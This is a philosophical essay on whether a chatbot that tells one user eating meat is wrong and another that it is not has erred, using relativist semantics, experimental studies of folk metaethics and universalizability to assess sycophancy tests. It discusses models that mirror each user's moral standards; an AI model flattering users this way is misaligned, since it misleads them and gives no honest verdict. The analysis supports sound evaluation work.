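MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that a shared proposition isn't enough for disagreement. Some philosophers think that "Joe is sitting" expresses a proposition that leaves out the time, so that it can be true at two o'clock and false at three. If you accept that proposition at two and I reject it at three, we may both be right. Kölbel had tried to secure real disagreement with a rule that nobody should believe what isn't true from their own perspective. If Kant thinks that punishing an innocent person is wrong and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart thinks it isn't, neither can adopt the other's belief without changing his mind. Ragnar Francén, whom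 Dreier quotes, replied that Kant and Smart might still agree about what each man's perspective implies, in which case they are no more in conflict than you and I are about Joe.

The model is the speaker of both answers, and an example in Crispin Wright's *Assessment-Sensitivity* (2016) shows why this matters. Tim likes stewed rhubarb and Paul doesn't. If Paul calls it delicious to please Tim, then on the intermediate view he says something false, even though Tim would say something true with the same words. If a model has its own fixed moral standards, it is in Paul's position with at least one of its two users. Both of its answers could be true only if its standards changed between the conversations.

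There is one way the asker's standards could still determine the right answer. Suppose Mary thinks a practice is permissible and asks Peter, who condemns it, whether it is wrong. On an influential theory of questions, the context in which someone asks a question determines its one true and complete answer. Mary is the one asking, so her standards would make "no" the correct answer, and Peter would be mistaken if he sincerely said "yes". Brogaard treats this as a problem for the intermediate view, since Peter seems to have answered properly. She proposes treating Mary's question as an open one or as a request for Peter's moral opinion. On the second reading, a user who asks a model whether eating meat is wrong wants the model's opinion, and repeating the user's own opinion doesn't provide it.

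Brogaard also allows speakers to adopt someone else's standards without saying so. If Mary asks what the president said about stem cell research, John may reply "It is morally wrong", meaning wrong according to the president. Brogaard's test for such a shift is whether adding "according to the president" would leave the truth of the reply unchanged. A model's answer might likewise carry an unstated "according to you". Its answers to the campaigner and the meat-eater could then both be true, but only as reports of what each already thinks. A user who wanted a verdict could reasonably feel misled.

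### When to assert and when to retract

If truth depends on who is judging, it is unclear what speakers should aim for. MacFarlane considers telling them to assert only what is true from some, most or all contexts of assessment. Requiring truth from only some contexts would permit almost any assertion. Requiring it from all of them would forbid every claim whose truth varies between judges, so a model that followed this rule would have to stay silent on whether eating meat is wrong if people's standards do give different verdicts. Requiring it from most contexts seems arbitrary, and it is unclear what "most" means if there are infinitely many possible judges.

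MacFarlane's 2014 book, *Assessment Sensitivity*, therefore uses the speaker's own standpoint. Wright sets out its two rules, which amount to the following:

- **Assertion:** you may assert a proposition only if it is true as used in your present context and assessed from that same context.
- **Retraction:** you must retract an earlier assertion if the proposition is not true as used in the earlier context and assessed from the context you are in now.

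The assertion rule can't distinguish assessor relativism from the intermediate view, because the speaker is also the judge at the moment of speaking. The two views differ over when a speaker must later retract a claim. When he was ten, MacFarlane used to say that fish sticks were delicious, and now he says that they aren't. On the intermediate view, he spoke truly as a boy and can let the claim stand, but on his own view he has to retract it, even though he broke no rule by making it. He notes in *Replies to Raffman, Stanley, and Wright* that retracting a claim need not involve admitting fault.

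Under assessor relativism, speakers decide whether to retract a claim by their own present standards rather than those of whoever objects. Otherwise, I might withdraw some claims because they were untrue by Bob's standards and others because they were untrue by Marie's, and what was left might be incoherent and reflect nobody's point of view. MacFarlane compares this to letting several gardeners with very different tastes prune the same bush. A model that abandons a moral claim merely because it is untrue by the user's standards therefore defers to the user more than this rule requires.

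### Why a conflict still proves an error

Even under assessor relativism, conflicting answers show that the model has made an error. Suppose it tells one asker that eating meat is wrong and another that it isn't. Anyone who assesses these answers judges both by their own standards, and no proposition is both true and false by the same standards. The two answers therefore can't both be true by any one assessor's standards, whether the assessor is the campaigner, the meat-eater, the tester or the model.

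MacFarlane gives the example of Abe and Ben, who disagree about whether apples are delicious. He argues that Abe's acceptance and Ben's rejection can't both be accurate when assessed from the same context, so if the two disagree from one judge's standpoint, they disagree from every judge's.

Judges can still differ about which answer is false. The campaigner will say that the model misled the meat-eater, and the meat-eater will say that it misled the campaigner. Relative to each judge, at least one answer isn't true, but it need not be the same answer for every judge. This isn't a problem for the tester, because the invariance test never identified which answer was false.

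The number of false answers can also vary between judges. Suppose 60 users hear that eating meat is wrong and 40 hear that it isn't. The campaigner will count 40 false answers if her standards condemn eating meat, and the meat-eater will count 60 if his permit it. Neither can count fewer than 40, so the earlier lower limit still holds for each judge. A tester who is undecided about meat can also rely on this limit, because it holds whichever verdict they reach, and even if their standards don't settle the matter.

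Each user may well have received an answer that was true by that user's own standards, but it doesn't follow that both answers are true. MacFarlane distinguishes the everyday word "true" from the technical phrase "true as used in one context and assessed from another". A tester who says "Hers is true for her and his is true for him" is using something like the technical phrase to describe how each user would assess the answer they received. Calling both answers true in the everyday sense would still be a contradiction.

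MacFarlane thinks that people can disagree without being in the same conversation, so the two users can disagree even if they never meet. For example, if he overhears ten-year-olds calling a knock-knock joke funny, he may think they are wrong, although they don't know he is there. A tester who reads two transcripts is in much the same position.

### A model that takes up each user's standards

If a model's standards stay fixed, answering "wrong" to one user and "not wrong" to another breaks the assertion rule at least once. If the model instead adopts each user's standards during the conversation, each answer is true by the standards it has when it answers, so neither breaks the rule.

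Even so, the two answers can't both be true from any one standpoint. Once the model adopts the meat-eater's standards, the answer it gave the campaigner is false by those standards, so under the retraction rule it ought to take that answer back. It may have no way to do so, and the campaigner will go on relying on the earlier answer.

This argument assumes that one speaker took part in both conversations. A defender of mirroring could reply that each conversation has its own speaker, with its own coherent set of claims. The comparison with the bush would then be much weaker, because no single bush would have several gardeners. Neither speaker would have to retract what the other said, but their answers would still conflict, so they couldn't both be true.

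### The case for judging answers by the user's standards

The rules so far give priority to the speaker's standpoint, but a chatbot's answer is for the user. If someone asks whether a curry is tasty, a helpful chatbot will try to predict whether that person would enjoy it. One could argue that a moral answer should likewise be true from the *user's* standpoint. On that view, the chatbot should tell the campaigner "wrong" and the meat-eater "not wrong", provided their standards actually support those verdicts.

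Andy Egan's work suggests a deeper reason for starting with the hearer. Egan (2023), in *Norms and Effects for Assertion and Retraction*, contrasts theories of speech that begin with the norms for an act with theories that begin with its effects. On a proposal of his that MacFarlane (2016) discusses in *Replies to Egan, Schroeder, and Harman*, someone who says "Vegemite is tasty" invites each hearer to think of themselves as disposed to enjoy Vegemite. Hearers who don't want to think of themselves that way should reject the claim. By analogy, someone who says "Eating meat is wrong" might invite each hearer to think of themselves as someone whose standards condemn eating meat. The campaigner should accept that claim and the meat-eater should reject it. If speakers should say only what their hearers should accept, the theory requires giving the two of them different answers.

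MacFarlane agrees that Egan's proposal gives a simple account of how such claims affect an audience, but he doubts that it explains disagreement. He imagines an exchange during the 2016 election campaign in which Egan says "Suppose that Trump wins the nomination" and he replies "No, suppose first that he doesn't". The two proposals conflict, but neither makes the other inaccurate. In a dispute about Vegemite, by contrast, each person's claim rules out the accuracy of the other's. Egan had also objected that, on MacFarlane's theory, a hearer can reject "This is tasty" while accepting its main message, that the speaker likes the taste. MacFarlane replies that a speaker who wanted to convey only that could say "I like it", and that someone who calls the food tasty is trying to do more.

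Neither reply shows that norms for hearers are a mistake. MacFarlane says he could have used them and that they might have been cleaner in some ways, but he chose norms for speakers because they required fewer rules. He also admits that a full theory should cover questions as well as assertions. His framework therefore doesn't license mirroring, but it doesn't prove that mirroring is improper.

Still, the case for the user's standpoint needs a further premise, that speakers should say only what their hearers should accept. A norm about what hearers should accept doesn't by itself imply this. A doctor may have to tell patients things that their present outlook gives them good reason to resist. Even if the premise is right, it makes both answers proper without making both true. Anyone who reads the two transcripts and follows Egan's norm will accept one answer and reject the other. On that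 premise, "The model should have answered differently" doesn't follow from "At least one of these answers is untrue".

The premise is also more plausible for the question about curry than for the one about meat. People who ask whether a dish is tasty usually don't want to know whether they have the right palate, but people who ask whether eating meat is wrong may well be wondering whether to change their standards. An answer that takes those standards for granted can't help them decide.

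MacFarlane's suggestion about why we have words like "tasty" gives relativists another reason to be wary of mirroring. He imagines a world in which people say only that foods taste good *to them*. That world would have much less controversy, but its people would lose a way of influencing one another. In *Relativism and Disagreement*, he proposes that disputes are uncomfortable and so push people toward shared tastes, which it is in their interest to have. If moral disputes have a similar purpose, a chatbot that agrees with everyone defeats that purpose. The campaigner and the meat-eater would each leave more settled in their views and no closer to agreement.

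### Does MacFarlane think that moral truth is relative?

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman read MacFarlane as holding that there is a single moral truth. MacFarlane answers in his 2016 replies that he takes no stand on the question. His book gives a relativist account of "ought" in which what someone ought to do can depend on what the person judging the matter knows, but the standards for how that information determines the best choice are the same for everyone. He kept these standards fixed for simplicity, not because he thought he could refute moral relativism.

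A moral relativist could let the standards vary too, and would then have to decide whose standards count. Gilbert Harman defended the kind of relativism that uses the speaker's standards. MacFarlane agrees with Elizabeth Harman that it would be better to use the standards of whoever is judging, and thinks this would protect moral relativists from some of the usual objections.

But he doesn't think his arguments about "tasty" carry over to "morally right". We are happy to call a food tasty when we like its taste, even if we know that other people's tastes differ, which makes it hard to believe that tastiness is the same for everyone. He finds it much easier to defend the belief that moral rightness is the same for everyone. He still suggests an indirect route to moral relativism. "Tasty" seems to mean "tastes good", so if the word "good" is what makes the truth of claims about tastiness relative,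 the truth of claims about a "good person" or a "good action" might be relative too. He presents this as a line of research that has barely begun.

So the leading theorist of assessor relativism hasn't argued that moral truth is assessor-relative. Anyone using his framework to defend a chatbot's changing moral answers needs a separate argument for moral relativism. Even if that argument succeeded, the chatbot's two answers would still conflict.

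### Wright's and Dreier's objections

Wright doubts that anything in ordinary speech could show that truth varies with the judge. Retractions alone can't, because people also retract claims when they get new evidence. A climber on a misty ridge says that a peak could be the summit, then studies a map and takes it back. A retraction would support relativism only if nothing was misleading about the speaker's original grounds. Suppose the campaigner ate meat as a teenager and said there was nothing wrong with it, but now takes that back. If she thinks she failed to notice how much animals suffer, realists can explain her retraction.

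MacFarlane replies that he has a different argument against treating tastiness as an objective property. If people thought it was objective, they would hesitate far more to call things tasty when others disagreed. Given what he told Elizabeth Harman, this reply helps a relativist about morality much less.

Wright also suggests that we may not need relative truth. It may be enough to describe when people can make a claim and when they should withdraw it. "I like this pâté" and "This pâté is delicious" both express the speaker's enjoyment, but if the speaker's mouth was numb from a visit to the dentist, that is a reason to withdraw only the second. Wright thinks the speaker also has a reason to withdraw it if nobody else likes the pâté, or because of how the farmer treated the geese. MacFarlane answers that a list of such conditions isn't enough, because "delicious" can occur in any number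 of more complicated sentences, and a theory must explain them all. He adds that if Wright had a theory that explained them in the same way as MacFarlane's, it would hardly matter whether its central notion was called "truth" or "foo".

A tester doesn't have to settle this dispute. On Wright's alternative, the everyday word "true" is as thin as it is for quasi-realists, so anyone who calls both answers about meat true still contradicts themselves.

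Dreier objects to the proof itself. He points out that a theory can declare two claims incompatible from every standpoint even when the people who made them don't disagree. Suppose Egan, in Canberra, thinks "Sydney is nearby", and someone in Boston thinks "Sydney is not nearby". We could invent a relativist theory of "nearby" on which each judge assesses both thoughts from the judge's own location. No judge could then count both thoughts as accurate, but it would be absurd to conclude that one of the two people had made a mistake. Dreier also imagines people who say "It is throbby in here" when they have a headache, and who challenge each other's claims according to how their own heads feel. They could follow all of MacFarlane's rules for challenging and defending claims without ever really disagreeing.

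The natural reply is that we don't use "nearby" in this way. Nobody who moves from Canberra to Boston takes back the claim that Sydney was nearby. MacFarlane's suggestion about shared tastes may explain why, since arguing can bring people's tastes together but can't move anyone closer to Sydney. Dreier thinks this explanation is backwards, because another person's attitude makes me uncomfortable only if I already see it as disagreeing with mine. He also describes two people with headaches and a single dose of painkiller. One thinks everybody ought to endure pain without drugs, and the other thinks everybody ought to take them. Their plans are compatible, since only one wants the dose, but they plainly disagree.

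Given this objection, the proof shows only that the two answers about meat conflict *if* people judge moral claims as assessor relativists say they do, and whether they do is partly a question for experiments. But moral talk certainly seems unlike talk about what is nearby. Once we know where Egan is, we have nothing left to argue about, whereas the campaigner can know everything about the meat-eater's standards and still think he is mistaken. Dreier tentatively suggests that two attitudes disagree when one person couldn't coherently hold both, though he doubts that he can say why some attitudes have to be coherent in this way. If he is right, a model that sincerely held both of its answers about meat at once would be incoherent, but two users who each held one of them would not be.

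The table compares the three theories for a model that tells one user that eating meat is wrong and another that it isn't.

| | Speaker subjectivism | Intermediate view | Assessor relativism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the content of "Eating meat is wrong" change? | Yes, with the standards that "wrong" picks out | No | No |
| Can both answers be true? | Yes, if each question is about the asker's standards, or if the model's own standards count and change between conversations | Yes, if the standards that count differ between the two conversations | No, not as judged from any single standpoint |
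| What does a failed invariance test show? | At least one untrue answer if the model's standards count and stay fixed; possibly no error if the asker's count | At least one untrue answer if the model, as the speaker, supplies the standards and they stay fixed | At least one untrue answer by any judge's standards, though judges may differ about which it is |

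## Do ordinary speakers expect one moral answer for everyone?

The meaning of a moral question depends largely on how people use moral words. If users who ask "Is it wrong to eat meat?" expect one answer for everyone, the test fits their question. But if they are asking about their own standards, as one version of speaker subjectivism implies, a tester who treats different answers to different users as an error has misread the question.

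Many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people expect one answer. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) quotes Michael Smith's view that ordinary people seem to think moral questions have correct answers, and that objective moral facts make them correct. Psychologists and philosophers have since tested this, usually by describing two people who judge the same act differently and asking whether at least one of them must be mistaken. A tester makes a similar inference from two conflicting answers.

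### Ethics compared with fact and taste

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste. The students said how far they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked five statements, two of them ethical, on which a student held a firm view, and told the student that someone else had disagreed. Students scored 3 for objectivity on a statement if they had called it true or false and then said the other person was surely mistaken. They scored 1 if they had called it an opinion and thought that perhaps neither person was mistaken, and 2 if their responses were mixed.

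The average was 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for ethics, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for taste. In a second experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer about whether each statement was true. Ethics scored 2.60 and facts 2.70, a difference that was not statistically significant. So these students treated the ethical statements they felt strongly about much more like facts than like tastes.

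But their answers depended heavily on the topic. In the second experiment, 83 percent thought there could be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad, but only 22 percent thought so about abortion and 17 percent about assisted death. Only nine of the 76 gave the same response for all eight ethical statements. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, argues that early studies like this one show that most people are pluralists, who treat some moral issues as objective and others as not objective.

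This is awkward for testers, who tend to ask about issues like abortion because a model is unlikely to change its answer about bank robbery. But someone who thinks the abortion question has no correct answer can still accept the asker-invariance assumption, because that view doesn't commit them to a different correct answer for each asker.

### Judges from other cultures

Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that people gave objectivist answers because they imagined two people much like themselves. Similarly, someone in New York who hears that January is a summer month will assume the speaker is mistaken, until they learn that the speaker lives in Australia.

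To test this, the researchers told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about Dylan, who tries out an expensive new knife by stabbing a passerby. A classmate thinks this is wrong, and another judge thinks it is permissible. For some students the other judge was a fellow student. For others it was a Mamilon, from an invented warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated the claim that at least one of the two judges must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree).

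Khoo and Knobe (2018) later used the same story in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*. They recruited people online, and about half of them rated a similar claim. The table gives the average ratings.

| Experiment | Total participants | Judge from same culture | Judge from Amazonian tribe | Extraterrestrial judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, one judge per student | 223 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
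| Sarkissian and colleagues, all three judges per student | 61 | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment | 248 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment | 521 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

People were less inclined to think that somebody had to be wrong when the judge was stranger. A group of 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern. It persisted when students saw all three judges side by side, so they apparently didn't regard the difference in their answers as a mistake. They also didn't think that every opinion was equally right. In another of Sarkissian and colleagues' experiments, students gave an average rating of 3.3 when a Mamilon saw nothing wrong in robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, but 5.5 when a Mamilon held a false belief about pasta or Napoleon.

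Sycophancy tests often use personas from a single country, such as Fu and colleagues' groups of American voters. These tests most resemble the same-culture condition, in which people tended to say that someone must be wrong. The findings don't give the same support to tests that compare askers from very different societies.

Even the relativist answers in these experiments don't clearly favour fitting a verdict to the asker, because the experiments changed who was judging the act. Sarkissian and colleagues also varied whether the wrongdoer was American or Algerian. This had no overall effect, but the judge's identity still did. They infer that people apply the judge's own standards. When two users ask a chatbot about meat, the chatbot is the judge both times. If its standards stay the same but its answers conflict, people who think this way should still conclude that it can't be right both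 times.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Moore argued that people who disagree about whether an action is right must be contradicting each other. Khoo and Knobe tested this claim. In their story, Sam says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim replies, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Some participants rated whether at least one of the two speakers must be incorrect. Others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject Sam's claim by saying "No".

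Ratings for "No" were 5.6 when the speaker was from the same culture, 5.0 when the speaker was from the Amazonian tribe and 5.4 when the speaker was an extraterrestrial, with no significant difference. In the second experiment, participants rated the statement that the two speakers disagree, and the average was at least 5.8 in every condition. So people still saw a disagreement even as they became less sure that anyone was incorrect. In a third experiment, with 299 people, this gap did not appear for a factual dispute. When an extraterrestrial claimed that Napoleon went into battle in a helicopter, the average rating was 5.6 for rejecting the claim and 5.2 for saying that someone was incorrect.

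Khoo and Knobe suggest that speakers propose what their conversation should take for granted, and that these proposals can conflict even when both claims are true. This helps contextualists such as Björnsson and Finlay, who also explain moral disagreement without contradiction. It also means a tester can't show that "wrong" and "not wrong" exclude each other just by pointing out that the campaigner and the meat-eater would argue if they met.

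But the results don't show that people generally think both sides are right. Even when the disagreement involved an extraterrestrial, the average rating for "at least one must be incorrect" was close to the midpoint of 4, and individual ratings varied widely.

### Do people take back what they said?

MacFarlane's retraction rule also predicts that speakers must take back earlier claims that are untrue by their present standards. Researchers have tested this mainly on claims about taste and about what "might" be so, which relativists treat similarly.

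Knobe and Yalcin (2014), in *Epistemic modals and context*, adapted one of MacFarlane's examples for an experiment with 159 people. Sally has no way of knowing where Joe is and says, "Joe might be in Boston." An email then arrives from Joe, who is in Berkeley. Participants agreed that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said, but they didn't tend to agree that it was false. When Sally instead said that Joe *was* in Boston, participants' ratings of retraction and falsity hardly differed. People can therefore think a retraction is appropriate without thinking the original claim was false.

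Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, repeated the experiment and, in an added version, asked people whether Sally was *required* (the word in MacFarlane's rule) to take her claim back. People again found a retraction appropriate but denied it was required. Marques, in *Falsity and Retraction*, also reports experimental evidence against relativism about "might".

To test claims about taste, Kneer used MacFarlane's example of fish sticks. John calls them delicious when he is five but no longer likes them twenty years later. Participants firmly rejected both the suggestion that his childhood claim was false and the suggestion that he was required to take it back. The result about taking it back may not mean much, since it would be odd to require anyone to retract a remark about fish sticks made at age five. The result about falsity is more damaging to relativism, because a relativist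 would expect people to judge the old claim by John's present taste.

Some relativists answer that people may choose to judge a claim from the situation in which the speaker made it. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, object that this makes it unclear what result would count against relativism. That seems right, although it shows only that the more flexible theory is hard to test.

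None of these retraction experiments used a moral claim, and MacFarlane doubts that his arguments about taste apply to morality. People may be more willing to call a moral opinion they used to hold false than a childhood remark about how fish sticks taste.

### Did participants understand the question?

Critics of this research think many participants answered a different question than the researchers intended. *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (Pölzler and Wright 2019) lists ten worries about the earlier studies. For example, a participant may say that neither person is mistaken because both had good reasons, or call a statement an opinion because people disagree about it. Participants may also report their moral views when the researcher wants their views on the nature of morality.

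An early study by Shaun Nichols, which Sarkissian and colleagues describe, illustrates the last problem. In the study, John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it isn't. Participants could answer that hitting is okay, so John is right; that it is not okay, so Fred is right; or that there is no fact of the matter. About 78 percent chose one of the first two answers. But participants could condemn hitting only by choosing an objectivist answer.

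Misreadings can also make people look more relativist than they are. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, changed the design of the extraterrestrial experiments, partly by varying whether the alien could understand the harmful action, and found high rates of objectivism. People who say that a Pentar needn't be wrong about the stabbing may mean only that a creature with no grasp of the harm isn't to blame for its opinion.

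Sarkissian and colleagues had anticipated one of these worries, that "incorrect" might mean "unreasonable". They asked some of 90 students whether the Mamilon or the classmate must have an incorrect belief, and the rest whether one of them must lack good reason for their belief. The average answer about incorrectness was lower for moral cases (2.93) than for factual ones (4.67), but the average answer about good reasons was higher for moral cases (4.4 against 3.0). Students who had confused the two ideas wouldn't have produced opposite patterns. This is a good reply to that worry, but it doesn't answer Sousa and colleagues.

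Pölzler and Wright tried to address most of the worries at once. They explained the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about morality, checked that participants understood it, and offered answer options that matched the main philosophical theories. They excluded 55 of the 172 participants, mostly for signs of carelessness or poor understanding. The remaining 117 gave anti-realist answers 77 percent of the time in tasks about morality in general and 89 percent in tasks about particular statements.

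These figures seem to count heavily against the invariance test, but Pölzler and Wright's "anti-realist" category includes views that are compatible with it. In their central task, two people from the same culture disagree about a moral matter. Only one of the available answers says that both are right, on the ground that individuals' own beliefs determine moral truth. It accounted for about 47 percent of answers when the matter was unspecified and about 42 percent across ten particular statements, from 33 percent on whether men who violently punish their children are cruel to 59 percent on early abortion. Another 24 percent or so of the answers about particular statements were culturally relativist. People who gave those answers thought that one of two members of the same culture must be wrong, and would call both right only if they came from cultures with opposing views. (The published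 percentages add up to slightly more than 100, so they are approximate.)

On these numbers, a little under half of the answers conflict with the tester's inference when the askers share a culture, and about two thirds do when they come from cultures that disagree. This is still a serious challenge to that inference, especially on topics like abortion.

How much weight it deserves depends on whether the new design worked. Most tasks offered four anti-realist options and only two realist ones, so careless answers would tend to count as anti-realist. Only 35 percent of the student participants correctly sorted all 14 practice sentences into moral judgements and claims about morality at the first attempt, although many later corrected their mistakes. Pölzler and Wright reply that they required written explanations. They also report a separate study in which people who did the same disagreement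 tasks mostly gave realist answers about science and anti-realist answers about conventions and preferences. So the tasks do measure something, but the survey took 45 minutes on average and included a lot of instruction, which may have changed the opinions it was meant to record.

### From usage to meaning and truth

Even if everyone understood the question, their answers wouldn't directly reveal what "wrong" means, because answers also depend on what people believe about the world. Khoo and Knobe imagine one person who says that the speed of light "here" is 186,000 miles per second and another, somewhere else, who says that the speed of light "here" is not. People who know that light has the same speed everywhere will say that one of them must be incorrect, even though "here" refers to a different place each time. Similarly, someone who assumes that every culture's standards condemn random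 stabbing might say that two people who disagree about Dylan can't both be right.

The step from what people mean to what is morally true is harder still. Mackie thought that ordinary people speak as if there were objective moral facts, and that they are mistaken. Realists can likewise say that people who think both sides of a moral disagreement are right are mistaken. Some realists argue that if morality seems objective to ordinary people, we have some reason to believe that it is, and Pölzler and Wright suggest that their results may reverse this presumption. At most, that affects who has to argue first, and it can't settle whether eating meat is wrong.

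Users may also differ in whether they expect a single moral answer. The National Humanities Center's *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010) describes an experiment in which people who scored higher on openness to experience, a standard personality trait, were more likely to say that when two people disagree about an act, neither has to be wrong.

These experiments all concern statements, but users in an invariance test ask questions, which needn't be about the user's own standards. A more direct experiment would show participants two conversations, one where a chatbot tells the campaigner that eating meat is wrong and another where it tells the meat-eater that it isn't. The researchers could then ask participants what each user had wanted to know and whether the chatbot had told either user something false.

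## Which facts about the asker can change the right answer?

People who expect one moral answer for everyone still accept that a doctor and a plumber may have different duties when a stranger collapses in the street. The asker-invariance test allows for this because it assumes that the two askers don't differ in any relevant way. Applying the test therefore requires knowing which facts about an asker are relevant.

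### Reasons that refer back to the person who has them

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1980) defends moral realism but denies that it implies everyone has the same reasons. If Maya has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, so that reason is *agent-neutral*. If she badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, she has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether she does, so her reason is *agent-relative*.

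An agent-relative reason is one whose full statement refers back to the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with two principles, where *p* is any person and *A* is any act:

- If *A* will make someone happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.
- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, *p* has a reason to promote *A*.

Both principles apply to everyone. But the second gives you a reason to phone your friend and a stranger a reason to phone theirs, because *p* also appears in its condition. Derek Parfit, who coined the two terms, distinguished theories that give everyone common aims from those that give different people different aims.

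Suppose two parents are on a river bank and each has a child drowning in the river. Each asks, "Which child should I save first?" If parents have special reasons to protect their own children, the correct answers name different children. Both answers follow from a single principle that is true whatever either parent thinks, so the difference between them doesn't make morality a matter of opinion.

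Nagel suggests that promises work in much the same way. You shouldn't break a promise just to gain some benefit, even though you wouldn't have to give up a similar benefit to stop someone else from breaking one. In his main example, you have had a car accident on a lonely road and your friends in the car are badly hurt. The only person with a car is an old woman who is terrified of you and has locked herself in her bathroom. She might tell you where the keys are if you twisted her grandchild's arm. A twisted arm is a smaller evil than leaving your friends without a hospital, yet there seems to be a powerful reason not to twist it. That reason counts against *your doing* it, not just against its happening. So someone who would have to do the twisting and someone who could only prevent it may need different advice, even if the same harm is at stake.

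Nagel isn't sure that reasons of this last kind exist. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), he is also less confident about special obligations to our children and others close to us, because a purely agent-neutral theory might account for them.

Samuel Scheffler, in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), defended a permission. Consequentialists think that people should always do whatever has the best results overall. Scheffler thought that people may give their own lives extra weight, and so needn't always sacrifice themselves for a greater good. On his proposal, a person may choose an act *P* over the best available act *O* if

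*V*(*O*) − *V*(*P*) ≤ *M* × *c*,

where *V* is the overall value of an act's results, *c* is what the person would give up by choosing *O*, and *M* is a multiplier that sets how much extra weight people may give themselves. Suppose *M* is 10, and Leah and Omar can each bring strangers a benefit of 20. Helping would cost Leah 5 and Omar 1. In Leah's case the best act is better than doing nothing by 15, which is less than 50, so she may decline. In Omar's case it is better by 19, which is more than 10, so he has to help. A consequentialist would tell both of them to help.

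In a review of Scheffler's book and Nagel's lectures, Kagan (1984) complains that most moral philosophers introduce such permissions without any defence. He thinks that intuitions in their favour are not enough and that we need to find the reasons behind them.

### Treating like cases alike

Even if some reasons are agent-relative, two people can't have different duties without some basis for the difference. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, says that we can't judge an act right for A and wrong for B unless we can find some difference in their natures or circumstances that is a reasonable ground for different duties. The mere fact that A and B are different people isn't enough. Philosophers call this principle *universalizability*.

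Sidgwick thought the principle self-evident. In 1963, R. M. Hare derived it from the meaning of moral words. He argued that anyone who calls an act wrong is relying on a general rule, and is therefore committed to calling any relevantly similar act wrong too.

Let *R*(*u*) be the list of asker *u*'s relevant features for a question *q*. Universalizability then implies that

if *R*(*u*) = *R*(*u'*), then *C*(*q*,*u*) = *C*(*q*,*u'*).

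The converse doesn't hold, since someone with £50,000 in savings may have the same duty to give as someone with £51,000. The test must therefore treat contradictory answers to *u* and *u'* as proof of an error only when *R*(*u*) = *R*(*u'*).

Sidgwick admits that his principle gives incomplete guidance. Its main effect is to put the burden of proof on whoever treats two people differently. This is useful to a tester, because someone who defends a model's changed answer must name a difference between the two askers and explain why it matters, and a difference in what they want to hear is unlikely to be enough.

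### Captain Vere's decision

In 1965 the philosopher Peter Winch argued that some moral judgements are not universalizable. His example comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. A ship's officer falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor on a British warship, of plotting mutiny. Billy's stammer stops him from answering, so he strikes the officer and kills him. Captain Vere thinks Billy is morally innocent, but decides he must enforce naval law in wartime and has him hanged.

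Winch concluded that he himself could not have condemned Billy, but not that Vere had acted wrongly. He thought that someone deciding what to do in such a situation may be finding out what is morally possible for them, rather than what anyone in that situation ought to do. "I must condemn him" could then be right for Vere, and "I must not" right for Winch. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* defends this argument against realists who would insist that one of the two men was mistaken, probably because he had misperceived the situation.

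Someone can reject universalizability in this way without being a moral sceptic. *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) makes the same point about more recent challenges, which deny only that what is good or bad for one person must also be good or bad for anyone else in a similar situation.

A defender of universalizability can reply by adding more to *R*. If Vere and Winch differ in character, and that difference affects what each of them should do, then they are not alike in the relevant respects and the principle permits different verdicts. Winch might object that Vere thinks about Billy, the law and the danger of mutiny, and doesn't treat his own character as a reason to condemn him. But a fact can affect what someone should do without entering into their reasoning. For example, an exhausted driver should stop even if he hasn't noticed that he is tired.

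This reply wouldn't work if the two men also had the same character. But perhaps the reasons on each side are so evenly balanced that either decision is permissible. In that case, the correct answer to "May I condemn him?" is yes for both men, and each is mistaken only in thinking that he *must* decide as he does. *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) makes a different criticism, that Winch's examples show only that we face moral dilemmas when moral theory fails to provide an answer.

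I think the first reply succeeds in most realistic cases, because two people who reach opposite decisions after serious thought will usually differ in some way that could matter. But even if Winch is right, his argument does little to excuse a chatbot that mirrors its users. He was writing about people who must act and who learn something about themselves by deciding. A chatbot that advises a captain can't make that discovery for him. The argument also doesn't apply to a question such as "Is it wrong to hang an innocent man?", which isn't about what the person asking can bring themselves to do.

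### Who decides what belongs in R?

Deciding which features to include in *R* is a moral judgement. In everyday cases, a consequentialist and a defender of special duties will often agree about what parents should do, because parents are usually in the best position to help their own children. Sidgwick, a utilitarian, thought that even someone who aims at everyone's good should in practice concentrate on a limited number of people, mostly those closest to them.

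The two disagree once the tester removes these practical advantages. Suppose two equally strong swimmers are the same distance from a drowning girl and a drowning boy, and one swimmer is the girl's father. A model tells the father he must save the girl first, and tells the other swimmer he may save either child first. A defender of special duties includes fatherhood in *R* and sees nothing wrong with the difference between the answers. A consequentialist who thinks the results would be equally good either way leaves fatherhood out and concludes that at least one answer is mistaken.

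If a tester's list of facts about the asker that can change the right answer leaves one out, the tester will accuse models of errors they haven't made. Adding facts that don't matter will make the tester miss real errors. If the list includes every fact about the asker, no model can fail, because no two askers ever match.

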